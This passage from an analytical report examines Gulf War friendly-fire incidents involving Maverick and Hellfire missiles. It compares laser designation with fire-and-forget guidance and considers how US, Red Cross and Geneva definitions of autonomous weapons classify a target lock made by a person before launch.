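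A Maverick may hit a friendly vehicle because the pilot chose the wrong target, because the seeker locked onto or moved to something the pilot didn't intend, or because the missile malfunctioned. The British deaths almost certainly happened because the pilots chose the wrong targets. The cause of the Marine deaths is much less clear.

### A flare beside the wrong vehicle

On the night of 29 January, a company of Marines in LAV-25 light armoured vehicles had been fighting Iraqi tanks near a border observation post for almost two hours. The U.S. Marine Corps' *With the 1st Marine Division in Desert Shield and Desert Storm* describes how they tried to point out a T-55 tank to A-10 pilots who could see almost nothing on the ground. The Marines fired tracer at the tank twice, but the lead A-10 pilot failed to find it both times.

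The pilot then dropped a flare as a reference point, and it landed a few metres behind one of the Marines' vehicles. The forward air controller, who directs aircraft from the ground, reported that the tank was 1,000 metres north-east of the flare. A missile from the second A-10 hit the Marine vehicle and killed seven of its eight crew.

The company commander first thought that enemy tanks had outflanked him, but a sweep with thermal sights found no Iraqi vehicles nearby. The commander of a neighbouring company had seen one A-10 drop the flare and the other fire. The Marines had withdrawn by 23:51, so the missile struck on the 29th, although some sources date the deaths to the 30th.

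### Four explanations for one missile

The official explanation changed within months. On 3 February the US Department of Defense blamed misidentification, because Iraqi armoured vehicles of similar shape were close by. By August, in its list of friendly-fire incidents, the department stated instead that the Maverick had "malfunctioned in flight". The Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, reprints that list.

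Journalists gave two more versions. Stewart Powell wrote in *Friendly Fire* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1991) that the missile had apparently lost its lock on an Iraqi target. Time reported that the Marine vehicle stood between the aircraft and an Iraqi tank, and that the vehicle's hot exhaust diverted the missile. A missile with no broken parts might switch from a tank to a hotter object nearby, so "malfunction" could mean either a fault or a working tracker that followed the wrong heat source.

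A Marine investigation found that the vehicle was about 6,000 metres from the pilot's intended target, according to the U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in the Persian Gulf, 1990-1991*. This is hard to reconcile with the controller's directions. If the tank was 1,000 metres from the flare, a target 6,000 metres from the Marine vehicle was roughly 5,000 metres or more from the tank. Either one of the figures is wrong, or the pilot was aiming at something other than the tank the controller had described. In the second case, he had chosen the wrong target before launch, regardless of what the missile did afterwards.

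The 6,000-metre figure also makes it unlikely that the tracker slid from one object to the other. The missile was an AGM-65D, whose three-degree wide field of view is far too narrow to show two objects 6,000 metres apart side by side. A vehicle directly between the aircraft and the target would have been outside the picture too. From a height of 1,000 metres, for example, a pilot looks down about 6 degrees at a tank nine kilometres away and about 18 degrees at a vehicle three kilometres away. The missile would have had to lose its target completely and then pick up the Marines.

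Time's version could be right only if the two vehicles were much closer together. Seen from 300 metres up, a tank four kilometres away and a vehicle three kilometres away are about 1.4 degrees apart, so with the crosshairs on the tank, both would just fit in the picture. Even then, a tight track gate should have kept the exhaust out of the calculation.

The position of the reference flare is the best reason to doubt a simple malfunction. A missile that failed at random could have come down anywhere in the desert, and was very unlikely to hit the vehicle right beside the flare. A pilot searching near the flare could easily have locked onto that vehicle by mistake. Or the seeker might have lost its target and followed the flare, which was very hot.

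Families of six of the dead Marines sued Hughes Aircraft, which made the missile, claiming a manufacturing defect. The Los Angeles Times' *Families Sue Hughes Over Gulf War Deaths* reports that their lawyer cited an interview with the A-10 pilot in the Marine Corps' report as evidence that the missile had failed and that the pilot had not targeted the Marines by mistake. Hughes denied the claims. The interview is important evidence, but a pilot who had unknowingly locked onto the wrong vehicle might have given a similar account.

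No court ever examined the cause. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co.* (1993), Judge Letts of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the families' suit, partly because the government had claimed the missile's capabilities, the A-10's tactics and the rules for opening fire as state secrets. He wrote that the families had no evidence against the manufacturer, but his ruling also stopped them from looking for any. He named pilot error and defective design among the defences that Hughes might have raised.

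### Two Warriors in clear weather

By about three in the afternoon of 26 February, a sandstorm had cleared and visibility was good. C Company of the 3rd Battalion, Royal Regiment of Fusiliers, had stopped to reorganise on flat, featureless desert with about 37 vehicles, including Warriors, tracked armoured vehicles that carry infantry. Engineers were about to blow up captured Iraqi guns, so the company commander ordered his men back inside their vehicles.

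As they obeyed, one Warrior exploded. The crew of another Warrior moved in front of it, and soldiers had just begun to carry the casualties away when the second Warrior exploded. Nine men died and 11 were injured. The soldiers had seen A-10s in the area but at first suspected mines.

Archie Hamilton, the armed forces minister, gave the British board of inquiry's findings in a written parliamentary answer that July (Hansard, 1991). Two earlier flights had attacked Iraqi armour at grid reference PT6857, and a British air liaison officer wanted the A-10s to attack the same target. The officer said he had passed them the grid reference. The pilots denied receiving it, and they searched for the target using a description from a departing F-16 pilot.

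The pilots had also heard that there were no friendly forces within 10 kilometres of the target. This was consistent with the real target's position, more than 20 kilometres east of the company. But the pilots applied it to the place where they thought the target was, so they had a reason to treat the British vehicles there as Iraqi.

The lead pilot flew over at 15,000 feet and again at 8,000 feet, looked through binoculars and saw no friendly markings. The pilots mistook the company for about 50 T-54 or T-55 tanks and support vehicles heading north. Each pilot then fired one infrared Maverick from about 9,000 feet, and each missile destroyed a Warrior.

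After the attack, the pilots reported a count of fifty vehicles. This was so unlike earlier descriptions of the target that the liaison officer asked where they had attacked. The flight leader gave PT418518, a grid reference about 27 kilometres from that of the intended target. The officer realised at once that this was the Fusiliers' position. If the pilots had reported the count and the position before firing, he could probably have stopped the attack.

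Both trackers probably worked as designed, since the two missiles hit two vehicles in the group that the pilots had decided to attack. The pilots maintained that they had positively identified the vehicles as enemy. The case supports the claim that a locked missile goes where a person sends it, but it also shows that this does not protect people whom the pilot has mistaken for the enemy. A data link would have been little help, because nobody discovered the error until after both missiles had hit.

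The company's vehicles carried the correct markings, an inverted V and fluorescent panels, though open hatches or equipment may have partly covered some of the panels. The crew of a reconnaissance flight sent afterwards could see the panels from 6,000 feet, which was below the A-10s' reported heights. They could also identify the types of vehicle from 14,000 feet, which makes the pilots' mistake harder to explain. But the liaison officer had sent that flight because he suspected the vehicles were British, so its crew probably knew better what to look for.

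The board could not establish why the pilots misidentified the Warriors, or whether they were at fault. It found no fault with the Fusiliers or the liaison officer. Some of the families rejected its account. In a debate that December, recorded in Hansard (1991), the MP John Hughes cited a newspaper report in which British soldiers said the aircraft flew as low as 150 feet. If they were right, the panels should have been easy to see. Hamilton repeated the board's account but ran out of time to answer the point about height.

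Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who commanded the American air campaign, said in 1991 that nobody could get a jury to convict anyone over the attack. In May 1992, an inquest jury in Oxford returned a verdict of unlawful killing. According to an MP's statement in Hansard (1992), the coroner had told the jurors to choose this verdict only if they thought the attack was reckless, not just careless. The jury had written statements from the pilots. The inquest was not a criminal trial, and English prosecutors had no power to charge foreign nationals with killings abroad.

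### Thirty-five American deaths

Friendly fire killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the war, or 24 per cent, by the Office of Technology Assessment's count. The deaths in its list of incidents break down as follows:

| Weapon | US deaths |
|---|---|
| Tank guns and tank machine guns | 18 |
| Maverick missile | 7 |
| TOW anti-tank missile | 4 |
| Hellfire missile | 2 |
| HARM anti-radar missile | 1 |
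| Aircraft bombs | 1 |
| Artillery | 1 |
| Other machine-gun fire | 1 |

One missile at Khafji caused all seven Maverick deaths in the table, which leaves out the nine British deaths. Tank crews caused about half of the American deaths, often at night or in rain. The four TOW deaths also happened near Khafji, about an hour before the Maverick struck. A TOW gunner guides the missile by keeping the sight on the target until impact, so human control throughout the flight doesn't prevent such deaths if the gunner is wrong about whose vehicle it is.

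The share depends partly on what counts as friendly fire. The Office of Technology Assessment's definition excludes purely mechanical failures, but the 35 deaths include seven it attributes to a malfunctioning Maverick and one from an artillery shell that burst early. Without those eight, the share falls to 27 of 148, or about 18 per cent. The cause at Khafji is unresolved, and how those seven deaths are classified noticeably changes the statistics for the whole war.

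The 24 per cent figure shocked people because military writers had often assumed about 2 per cent. It was so high partly because Iraqi forces killed few Americans, and partly because investigators could recognise many friendly-fire hits from traces of the depleted uranium in American tank rounds. The Office of Technology Assessment considers the 2 per cent figure far too low and suggests that 15 to 20 per cent may be normal.

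American forces launched 5,278 Mavericks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, so the three known hits on friendly vehicles amount to about one in 1,760 launches. This low rate does not measure how often pilots chose the wrong object. Most vehicles in front of them were Iraqi, and the count of friendly hits excludes cases where a pilot mistook a truck or a wreck for a working tank, or hit a civilian vehicle.

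### Markings, grid references and later wars

Coalition forces were using the main markings before the two attacks. They had prepared for the war with fluorescent panels, V markings and more than 15,000 infrared beacons. In July 1991 the Pentagon called the coalition's measures "only marginally effective" against friendly fire.

Other British cases in Hansard support that judgement. An American tank crew fired on two Scorpion reconnaissance vehicles from about 1,500 metres in good visibility, although both carried the inverted V. British tank crews using thermal sights hit a Spartan armoured vehicle from too far away to make out its V. At Khafji the A-10 pilots could barely see the ground, so visual markings would have been of little use.

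The Marines changed their procedures during the war. After two A-10s strafed Marine vehicles on 23 January, the Marines' commander moved a control line five kilometres north, and pilots had to coordinate any strike south of it with the Marines. After Khafji, a Marine officer qualified to direct air strikes joined each crew of the aircraft that controlled the attacks, with authority over an area that included southern Kuwait. The Office of Technology Assessment lists no A-10 attacks on American forces after 29 January. This is only weak evidence that the changes worked, because the office lists just two before that date and the fighting changed over the following weeks.

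The British board recommended that every mission briefing include a grid reference, or a latitude and longitude, and that pilots always acknowledge it. It also asked for a study of better ways for aircrew to recognise friendly vehicles. Malcolm Rifkind, the defence secretary, told Parliament in May 1992 that work on both was under way.

The acknowledged grid reference addresses a gap that clearly contributed to the Warrior attack, and results from training exercises support the idea behind it. A RAND study of 83 mock battles in California, cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, examined 18 cases of friendly fire. Knowing where neighbouring units were would have prevented half of them, and knowing the positions of individual friendly vehicles another third. The remaining sixth required a device to identify the vehicle itself. These were ground units firing on one another, so the proportions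 may differ for aircraft.

The US Army also developed an electronic device that lets one vehicle query another, which replies if it is friendly. But Larsen, in an Army monograph, warns that the Army planned to buy only 1,520 sets, so commanders would have to decide which units got them. In 1999 an Army officer working on identification told Garamone (*Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*) that American weapons could still kill at ranges too long for soldiers to tell friend from foe.

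In March 2003, as American and British forces prepared to invade Iraq, Stars and Stripes (2003) reported that experts disagreed about how much had improved. On 28 March an American A-10 again attacked a British vehicle by mistake, killing a soldier, according to the *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report*. The attack shows that pilots could still make this mistake 12 years after the 1991 attacks, but it doesn't prove that the changes failed, because nobody knows how many other attacks they prevented.

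## Laser designation compared with fire-and-forget

The A-10 pilots who fired at the British Warriors could not control either missile after launch. Semi-active laser guidance lets a person redirect the missile in flight, because the missile homes on laser light that a person or aircraft keeps on the target until impact. The best-known missile of this kind is Hellfire, which American attack helicopters carry against tanks. The US Navy and Marine Corps also adopted a laser-guided Maverick, the AGM-65E.

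### A coded spot of light

A designator is a laser with a sight. The operator puts the crosshairs on a tank and switches on the beam, a series of short, invisible pulses of near-infrared light. A three- or four-digit code sets the pulse rate, and the missile must be set to the same code. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Laser Designation Operations* (1999), a manual for all the American services, explains that a seeker won't detect a designator on a different code. Several crews can therefore attack targets in the same area without drawing one another's missiles.

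The pulses scatter when they hit the tank, and some of the light reaches the missile. In a common design, the seeker focuses this light onto a detector divided into four quarters. If $R$ is the light on the two right-hand quarters and $L$ the light on the two left-hand ones, the steering error is

$$e = \frac{R - L}{R + L}$$

With 60 units of light on the right and 40 on the left, the error is the difference divided by the total, or 0.2, and the missile steers to bring it back to zero. A second calculation does the same for up and down. Dividing by the total keeps the result steady as the spot gets brighter during the approach.

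This seeker needs no picture of the target. It stores only the laser's pulse code, so it holds even less information about the target than the trackers in Walleye, Maverick and Javelin do. If the operator swings the beam from a tank to an ambulance, nothing in the missile will keep it on the tank.

The operator always has to keep the laser spot on the target at the end of the flight, but not always at the start. Hellfire can lock onto the spot before or after launch. The Paveway II laser-guided bomb may need the beam only for the last eight to ten seconds, and Copperhead, a guided artillery shell, only for the last 13.

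One person may also hold the laser on the target while another fires the missile. A helicopter crew can launch a Hellfire from behind a hill while a soldier elsewhere designates the target. The crew may never see what the missile hits, so the soldier with the designator makes the final choice of target.

### Spill, smoke and a beam that points both ways

The spot gets wider with distance. In the manual's example, a beam that spreads by one milliradian makes a spot one metre wide at one kilometre. At four kilometres the spot would be four metres wide. A tank is only about 2.4 metres high, so some of the light would pass over it and land on whatever is behind it.

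The background can then reflect more laser light than the target. According to the manual, dirty olive-drab metal reflects 2 to 30 per cent of the light and vegetation 30 to 70 per cent. If a tank reflects 10 per cent and the bushes behind it 50, and the spot falls equally on both, the bushes reflect five times as much light as the tank. Designators with narrower beams reduce the problem, but an unsteady hand makes it worse.

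Smoke and dust weaken the beam and also reflect it, so a missile may steer for the smoke. A seeker can also lock onto light scattered close to the designator, or onto the designator itself. The manual therefore tells aircrews not to attack from within 10 degrees of the line between the designator and the target. It warns that this doesn't guarantee safety, because laser trackers on aircraft have locked onto the designator from outside that zone. Javelin and other missiles that lock onto a picture don't pose this danger, because they don't home on laser light.

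Laser guidance needs two clear lines of sight, one from the designator to the target and one from the target to the missile. A tank can break the first by driving behind a building. The second fails if the laser spot is on one side of the target and the missile approaches from the other.

How often crews overcome these problems depends a lot on training. GAO's *Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm* reports an average hit rate of 79 per cent for 71 Hellfires that six units fired between October 1990 and February 1991, but individual units' rates ranged from 25 to 100 per cent. At least two units went from 40 per cent to about 90 after extra training in techniques for maximising the missile's accuracy. The Army didn't normally practise these techniques, partly because its simulators couldn't reproduce smoke and dust. In a larger sample from the war, the average was about 76 per cent for 11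 units that had fired about 1,000 Hellfires (GAO, 1992). The units reported these figures themselves, so the figures have some of the weaknesses of the Maverick claims from the same war.

### Who can stop it, and at what cost

A person can intervene for at most the missile's flight time. The Hellfire figure below assumes the missile flies at its top speed of about 450 metres a second throughout, so a real flight takes somewhat longer. The Maverick figure uses the speed of 714 miles an hour given by Air & Space Forces Magazine.

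| Missile | Distance | Flight time | Can a person redirect it in flight? | Rough price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hellfire | 4 km | At least 9 seconds | Yes, by moving the spot | $70,000 to $150,000 |
| Laser Maverick | 8 km | About 25 seconds | Yes, by moving the spot | Up to about $110,000 |
| Javelin | 2 km | About 14 seconds | No | About $200,000 |

A Maverick fired from its full range of 20 miles would fly for about 100 seconds, long enough for the situation at the target to change considerably. A Hellfire operator has much less time to notice a problem, decide what to do and move the beam before the missile is too close to turn.

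Stopping the attack is also difficult. The Joint Chiefs' manual says that switching off the laser after release doesn't make friendly forces safe, because the weapon carries on in the direction it was going. The laser Maverick is safer because, if it loses the spot, it flies over the target and its warhead doesn't explode. With other weapons, the operator may do better to move the spot to empty ground. The manual allows operators to shift a weapon to another target nearby, but they have to move the beam slowly without interrupting it, and the weapon may miss altogether.

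The operator takes more risk in return for this control. A Javelin gunner can take cover after firing, but someone has to keep a laser on the target until the Hellfire arrives. Some vehicles have sensors that detect laser light, and according to the manual, operators should use the beam for as short a time as the weapon allows. Using a separate designator protects the helicopter crew but exposes the soldier who holds it.

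Cloud, fog and smoke interfere with both methods, so neither is clearly better in bad weather. Laser designation has an advantage against a tank that has cooled to the temperature of the ground, because the laser makes its own bright spot. Darkness doesn't weaken the beam, though the operator still needs a night sight to find and identify the target.

The prices in the table come from different years and versions, so they support only a loose comparison. A laser-guided shot plausibly costs less, because its seeker only needs to find a laser spot, whereas Javelin's must form an image using detectors that were very hard to make. The designator is expensive but reusable. The missile's price also excludes the risk to a helicopter or ground team that has to stay in view of the enemy, which could easily matter more.

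### Brimstone gets a laser

Britain's Brimstone started as a missile that could find tanks by itself, and later received a laser seeker so that a person could guide it. MBDA, a European missile manufacturer, developed it from Hellfire for fast jets. The original had a radar seeker, and CSIS, a research institute in Washington, says that target recognition software evaluated the radar's images. A crew could fire several at a column of armour without assigning a vehicle to each one. The original also had a direct mode, in which the pilot designated the target before release.

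This design suited an attack on massed armour, but British forces in Iraq and Afghanistan were fighting insurgents who moved among civilians. Defense Media Network reports that a school bus full of children looks much the same to the radar as a pickup truck full of insurgents. It also reports that the rules of engagement required a person to watch the attack until impact, and that fire-and-forget was no longer acceptable.

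Air Chief Marshal Sir Glenn Torpy, the head of the Royal Air Force, mentioned both Iraq and Afghanistan when he gave the first official confirmation of the laser seeker on 23 June 2008, though people usually describe it as an urgent response to the war in Afghanistan. FlightGlobal (2008) reported that the urgent funding was for Tornado aircraft in Iraq and, from early 2009, Afghanistan. Defense Media Network dates the new version's entry into service to 2008, with Tornados flying over both countries. The year may be right, but the Tornados were not due to replace the Harriers in Afghanistan until 2009, so any use in 2008 was probably over Iraq.

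The stated reasons also vary. Torpy said only that the change would give "more capability against the targets we're up against at the moment". The Ministry of Defence spoke of adapting existing weapons to their environment. FlightGlobal described the new seeker as adding a "man-in-the-loop" function to reduce targeting errors and harm to bystanders. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018) says that keeping an operator in the loop helps meet restrictive rules of engagement. Hawser's *Fire and Brimstone* instead emphasises a requirement for a missile accurate to within a metre in confined or urban areas.

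These accounts make it likely that human control was a main reason for the change, but the clearest statement of this comes from a trade publication, not from the officials who ordered the work. Accuracy and control also overlap, because the laser lets a person pick out one truck in a street and helps the missile hit that truck instead of the one beside it.

Brimstone kept its older fire-and-forget mode when the laser was added. MBDA's *Brimstone* (2025) lists three modes: laser alone, against stationary targets that show up poorly on radar; laser and radar together, against fast vehicles in cluttered surroundings; and fire-and-forget, against several targets at once. Britain could therefore use the same missile under close control in one war and with much less control in another. A reviewer who knows only that a Brimstone hit a vehicle can't tell whether a person had marked it.

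American designers combined the same two sensors in the opposite order, adding radar to Hellfire's laser guidance to make the Joint Air-to-Ground Missile. DOT&E's *Joint Air-to-Ground Missile (JAGM)* (2018) says that the combination reduces the aircraft's exposure to enemy fire, helps crews hit targets hidden by smoke and avoids alerting enemy vehicles. It also lists avoiding unwanted damage and sending an updated target location to a missile in flight as benefits. Radar thus lets crews avoid several weaknesses of the laser, but a crew that uses radar instead of the laser loses the laser spot, which shows the missile exactly which object a person has chosen.

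### A picture from the missile

The anti-tank missiles Spike and Akeron MP have a camera in the nose and let the gunner change the target after launch while staying behind cover. The longer-range infantry version of Spike, made by the Israeli company Rafael, exchanges pictures and commands with the gunner through an optical fibre, like the design that Hughes offered the Army before it chose Javelin. MBDA's Akeron MP, which the French army began to receive in 2017 under the name MMP, works similarly. Later Walleyes used a radio link for the same purpose.

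A gunner can lock either missile onto a target before launch and then take cover, as with Javelin. The gunner can also keep watching after launch and move the lock to another part of the vehicle, pick a different vehicle or steer the missile away. A third option is to fire from behind a hill and choose a target once one appears in the picture.

The missile's picture also improves during the flight. A vehicle 20 pixels wide at four kilometres is 40 pixels wide at two and 80 at one. A helicopter crew marking the vehicle with a laser while hovering four kilometres away sees it at the same size until impact. The missile's picture may therefore show that a supposed tank is a truck, which the crew may miss despite their longer look through the helicopter's sight.

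A picture link gives the gunner the best view of the target just before impact, when there is the least time to use it. At Javelin's average speed, a missile covers the last kilometre in about seven seconds. In that time the gunner has to recognise a mistake and find somewhere safe to send the missile. Some gunners will choose fire-and-forget instead, because they are under fire or have another target to engage. The link gives the gunner a chance to correct the attack, but an investigator would need to know whether the gunner was watching.

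### Two Hellfires on 17 February 1991

Shortly after midnight on 17 February 1991, three American Apache helicopters took off to look for Iraqi vehicles that ground troops had reported north of their line in southern Iraq. The battalion's commander was the gunner in the lead aircraft. He had worried about sending the helicopters so close to friendly troops on a dark, windy night, but his superior ordered the mission. About an hour later he fired two laser-guided Hellfires at an American Bradley fighting vehicle and an American M113 armoured carrier, killing two soldiers and wounding six.

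GAO investigated the attack and found that the main cause was a misread map reference. The commander measured the vehicles' position with his laser, and the helicopter's computer stored it. When he read from the list of stored positions, he read the line below the correct one, which gave the place where ground troops had told him to search. He reported that position to the ground commander, who recognised it as the location of the suspected enemy and told him to fire. The check was circular because the ground commander was confirming a reference his own side had supplied. The gunner repeated the mistake at least three times.

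According to the positions in GAO's transcript, the reported enemy location was about 3.6 kilometres from the helicopter, and the vehicles in the sight were between about 3.4 and 3.8 kilometres away, so the distance seemed right. But the reported location was almost due north, and the gunner was looking east-north-east. The vehicles were actually more than five kilometres from the place he reported. Another crew obtained a position much closer to the true one, but its gunner assumed that his navigation system was wrong.

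The gunner had doubts before he fired and told the other crews that it was hard to pull the trigger. At that distance, the first missile took at least eight seconds to arrive. While it was in the air, he said, "I hope it's enemy." His pilot told him to stay on the target, and he kept the laser on it until the missile hit. He then fired the second missile at the other vehicle.

Unlike a Maverick pilot, he still controlled the missile after launch. He could see the target and could have moved the laser spot onto empty desert. But he had no new evidence about whose vehicles they were. The thermal picture on his small screen had not changed, and the ground commander had already given him permission. The first report that the vehicles might be friendly came after both missiles had hit, though in time for the crews to stop firing their cannon at survivors walking away.

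A fire-and-forget missile would probably have hit the same vehicles. A missile that sent back a picture might have given the gunner a better view in the last few seconds, but only a thermal one at night, and he already expected to see the enemy. A few days later, a battalion commander from another division told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that distinguishing friendly from enemy vehicles was "exceedingly difficult" when the two sides were close together.

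An Apache from the same battalion had nearly caused a similar disaster two days earlier. In clear daylight, its gunner mistook a Bradley for an enemy vehicle and fired a Hellfire. The missile missed, apparently because he had selected the sight in his helmet instead of the main sight, so the laser pointed in the wrong direction. The Bradley's crew survived because of this second mistake, not because the gunner used his control of the beam during the flight to correct the first.

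On 1 February, a check before launch had worked. The same battalion commander was flying near the American line when his warning system indicated an enemy radar and, by his account, three vehicles fired at his helicopters. The crews gave the vehicles' position to the ground commander, who said it was about 300 metres from a friendly outpost and told them not to fire. They withdrew. A later search found no enemy vehicles in the area.

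## Why a lock before launch was counted as human selection

Most official definitions of autonomous weapons depend on who selected the target, not on whether the gunner can still control the missile after launch. The Apache gunner who hit two American vehicles on 17 February 1991 could have moved his laser off them while the missiles were in the air. A Javelin gunner can do nothing after launch, but in both cases a person selected the target.

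### The Pentagon's definitions

The Pentagon first issued its policy on autonomous weapons in November 2012. The current version is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can "select and engage targets" by itself after someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human selects the targets of a semi-autonomous system.

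The directive defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". Gunners use "identification" more strictly, to mean working out a vehicle's exact type or side. In the directive it seems to mean only picking something out, which a person can do while being wrong about what it is. On that reading, the A-10 pilots who mistook British Warriors for Iraqi tanks did select their targets.

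Applied to the weapons described so far, the directive gives roughly these results:

| Weapon | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Laser-guided Hellfire, wire-guided TOW | Not covered | The operator guides it by hand |
| Javelin, television or infrared Maverick | Semi-autonomous | The operator selects an object and the missile homes on it |
| Homing missile that locks on in flight | Semi-autonomous, on a condition | The crew's tactics must make it likely that the seeker finds only selected targets |
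| Harpy | Probably autonomous | It finds and attacks a radar that no operator has picked out |

The directive lists "fire and forget" munitions among semi-autonomous weapons. It describes them as munitions whose users rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that, when the seeker switches on, only selected targets are in its acquisition basket, the area in which it can find a target. Javelin fits better under a separate clause, on weapons that use autonomy to home in on targets an operator has selected, because its seeker is already tracking the tank at launch.

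The basket clause is much more permissive because it sets no minimum probability. If a missile flies for a minute before its seeker switches on, a tank driving at 30 kilometres an hour can move 500 metres, and the only vehicle in the basket may then be one that nobody chose.

An operator can also select a group instead of one object. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a particular model of tank does not. A crew that fired the original Brimstone at one column of armour would have chosen the column and left the missile to select the vehicles. That could still be semi-autonomous under the directive, so the label doesn't mean that a person chose the individual object.

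Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case where even the target group is uncertain. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The definition doesn't settle whether the drones may hunt for the separate tanks, a question that doesn't arise when a gunner locks onto one tank before launch.

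The classification determines how closely senior officials examine a weapon. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. A semi-autonomous weapon needs neither approval unless its makers or users intend it to work autonomously in some mode. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic have called for limits on these waivers.

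The directive's design rules still apply to semi-autonomous weapons. One rule requires a weapon to finish its attack within a time and area that match the operator's intentions. If it can't, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator. Javelin can't get more input after launch, and its electronic check for a lost lock can end a failed attack only if it detects the loss.

The definitions have changed little since 2012. According to Human Rights Watch, the 2023 version of the directive kept the old definition of an autonomous weapon. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reported that the core of the policy had not changed. In the summer of 2026 the White House published a memorandum giving the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. A replacement had probably not appeared by mid-October, when *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has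 a Definition Problem*, by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn for the Council on Foreign Relations, still linked to the 2023 text.

### The Red Cross definition

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that, once activated, can select and apply force to targets without further human intervention. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) explains that these weapons use sensors to detect features such as heat, shape or speed, and compare them with a target profile someone set in advance. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the operator may not know precisely which target the weapon will strike, or when and where.

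A Javelin gunner knows which object the missile is supposed to hit and, to within a few seconds, when it should arrive. The tracker compares each image with a stored patch taken from the one object the gunner marked, whereas a target profile describes any object of a certain kind. A missile locked before launch therefore seems to fall outside the Red Cross definition, as long as its tracker works in the classical way.

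This matters in practice because the Red Cross wants strict limits on the weapons its definition covers. ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to "military objectives by nature". A tank is military by nature, while a farmhouse becomes a military objective only because of how soldiers use it. If Javelin counted as an autonomous weapon, these two rules would forbid much of its use in Iraq and Afghanistan, where it was fired mostly at weapon crews, buildings and light vehicles.

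### The text negotiated in Geneva

Governments have been negotiating their own definition under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one government can block a text.

The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that the chair had put the word "identify" back in. This narrows the definition, because a weapon has to be able to do all three things. Only "engage" describes what Javelin does after launch, because a classical tracker can't identify a tank and the operator has already selected one.

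Under the same draft, a weapon can still count as autonomous when a person has set the parameters of its targets. A Harpy crew that enters a type of radar before launch has set such parameters but has not selected a particular target.

The draft also lists measures that states should take with autonomous weapons, such as making sure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time or that it can destroy or disable itself. Nobody can switch off a Javelin in flight. Governments that own thousands of such missiles therefore have a practical reason to keep them outside the definition, whatever they think about who chose the target.

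According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations (2026), the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Shortly before, the chair had put on record how the group understood its definition in paragraph 25. He said the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition, so the designers' purpose and the weapon's primary function don't matter. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but did not adopt them.

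The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and it selects among them, the weapon still falls within the definition. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation had supported adding "specific" to make the text more precise.

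The Geneva definition treats groups much as the Pentagon does, but its test of capability is stricter. The Pentagon's semi-autonomous class depends on what people intend a weapon to do. Just Security cites Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, though in practice an operator must still approve each attack. A rule requiring that approval could keep the drone in the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class, but on the chair's reading the drone would still fall under the Geneva definition.

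For Javelin and the first Walleye, both tests should give the same result, because neither missile has a setting that lets an operator send it to look for a target. The AGM-65D is slightly harder to classify because of its recapture routine. If that routine can lock onto an object nobody marked, a reviewer could argue that the missile can select a target, even though nobody intended it to.

The treaty's review conference met in Geneva that November and ended early on Saturday the 21st. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief,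 Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement". The Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

The definition could also still change. The December 2025 draft allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and Turkey said in September that it regarded paragraph 25 as descriptive and open to revision. A government worried about its fire-and-forget missiles could therefore ask for an explicit exclusion.

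### Five premises and the technical record

The case for counting a lock before launch as human selection has five premises. The record of Walleye, Maverick and Javelin supports some better than others.

1. The person sees the individual object before firing. This is normally true, but seeing an object doesn't mean knowing what it is, and pilots in 1991 could not always tell a tank from a truck.
2. The person marks that object. More exactly, the person marks part of a picture, which may turn out to show a shadow or a fire.
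3. The person fires within seconds or minutes of looking. Javelin's four-minute limit on running the seeker supports this, but the premise leaves out the flight, which can take a Maverick about 100 seconds.
4. The missile does not search. This is true while the tracker holds its lock, but a routine that tries to recapture a lost target is a brief search.
5. A missile that loses its lock usually misses. The Maverick test missile Hammer 22 did miss, but two AGM-65Ds in Utah followed hot spots or fires instead of their tanks, and a drifting tracker can leave its target without registering a break-lock.

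The argument depends most on the claims that a person marks the object and that the missile does not search, and the record supports both fairly well. The record gives much less support to the claim that a lost lock is harmless. The Maverick tests took place on ranges with little nearby to hit, but a missile that misses a tank in a town will still hit something.

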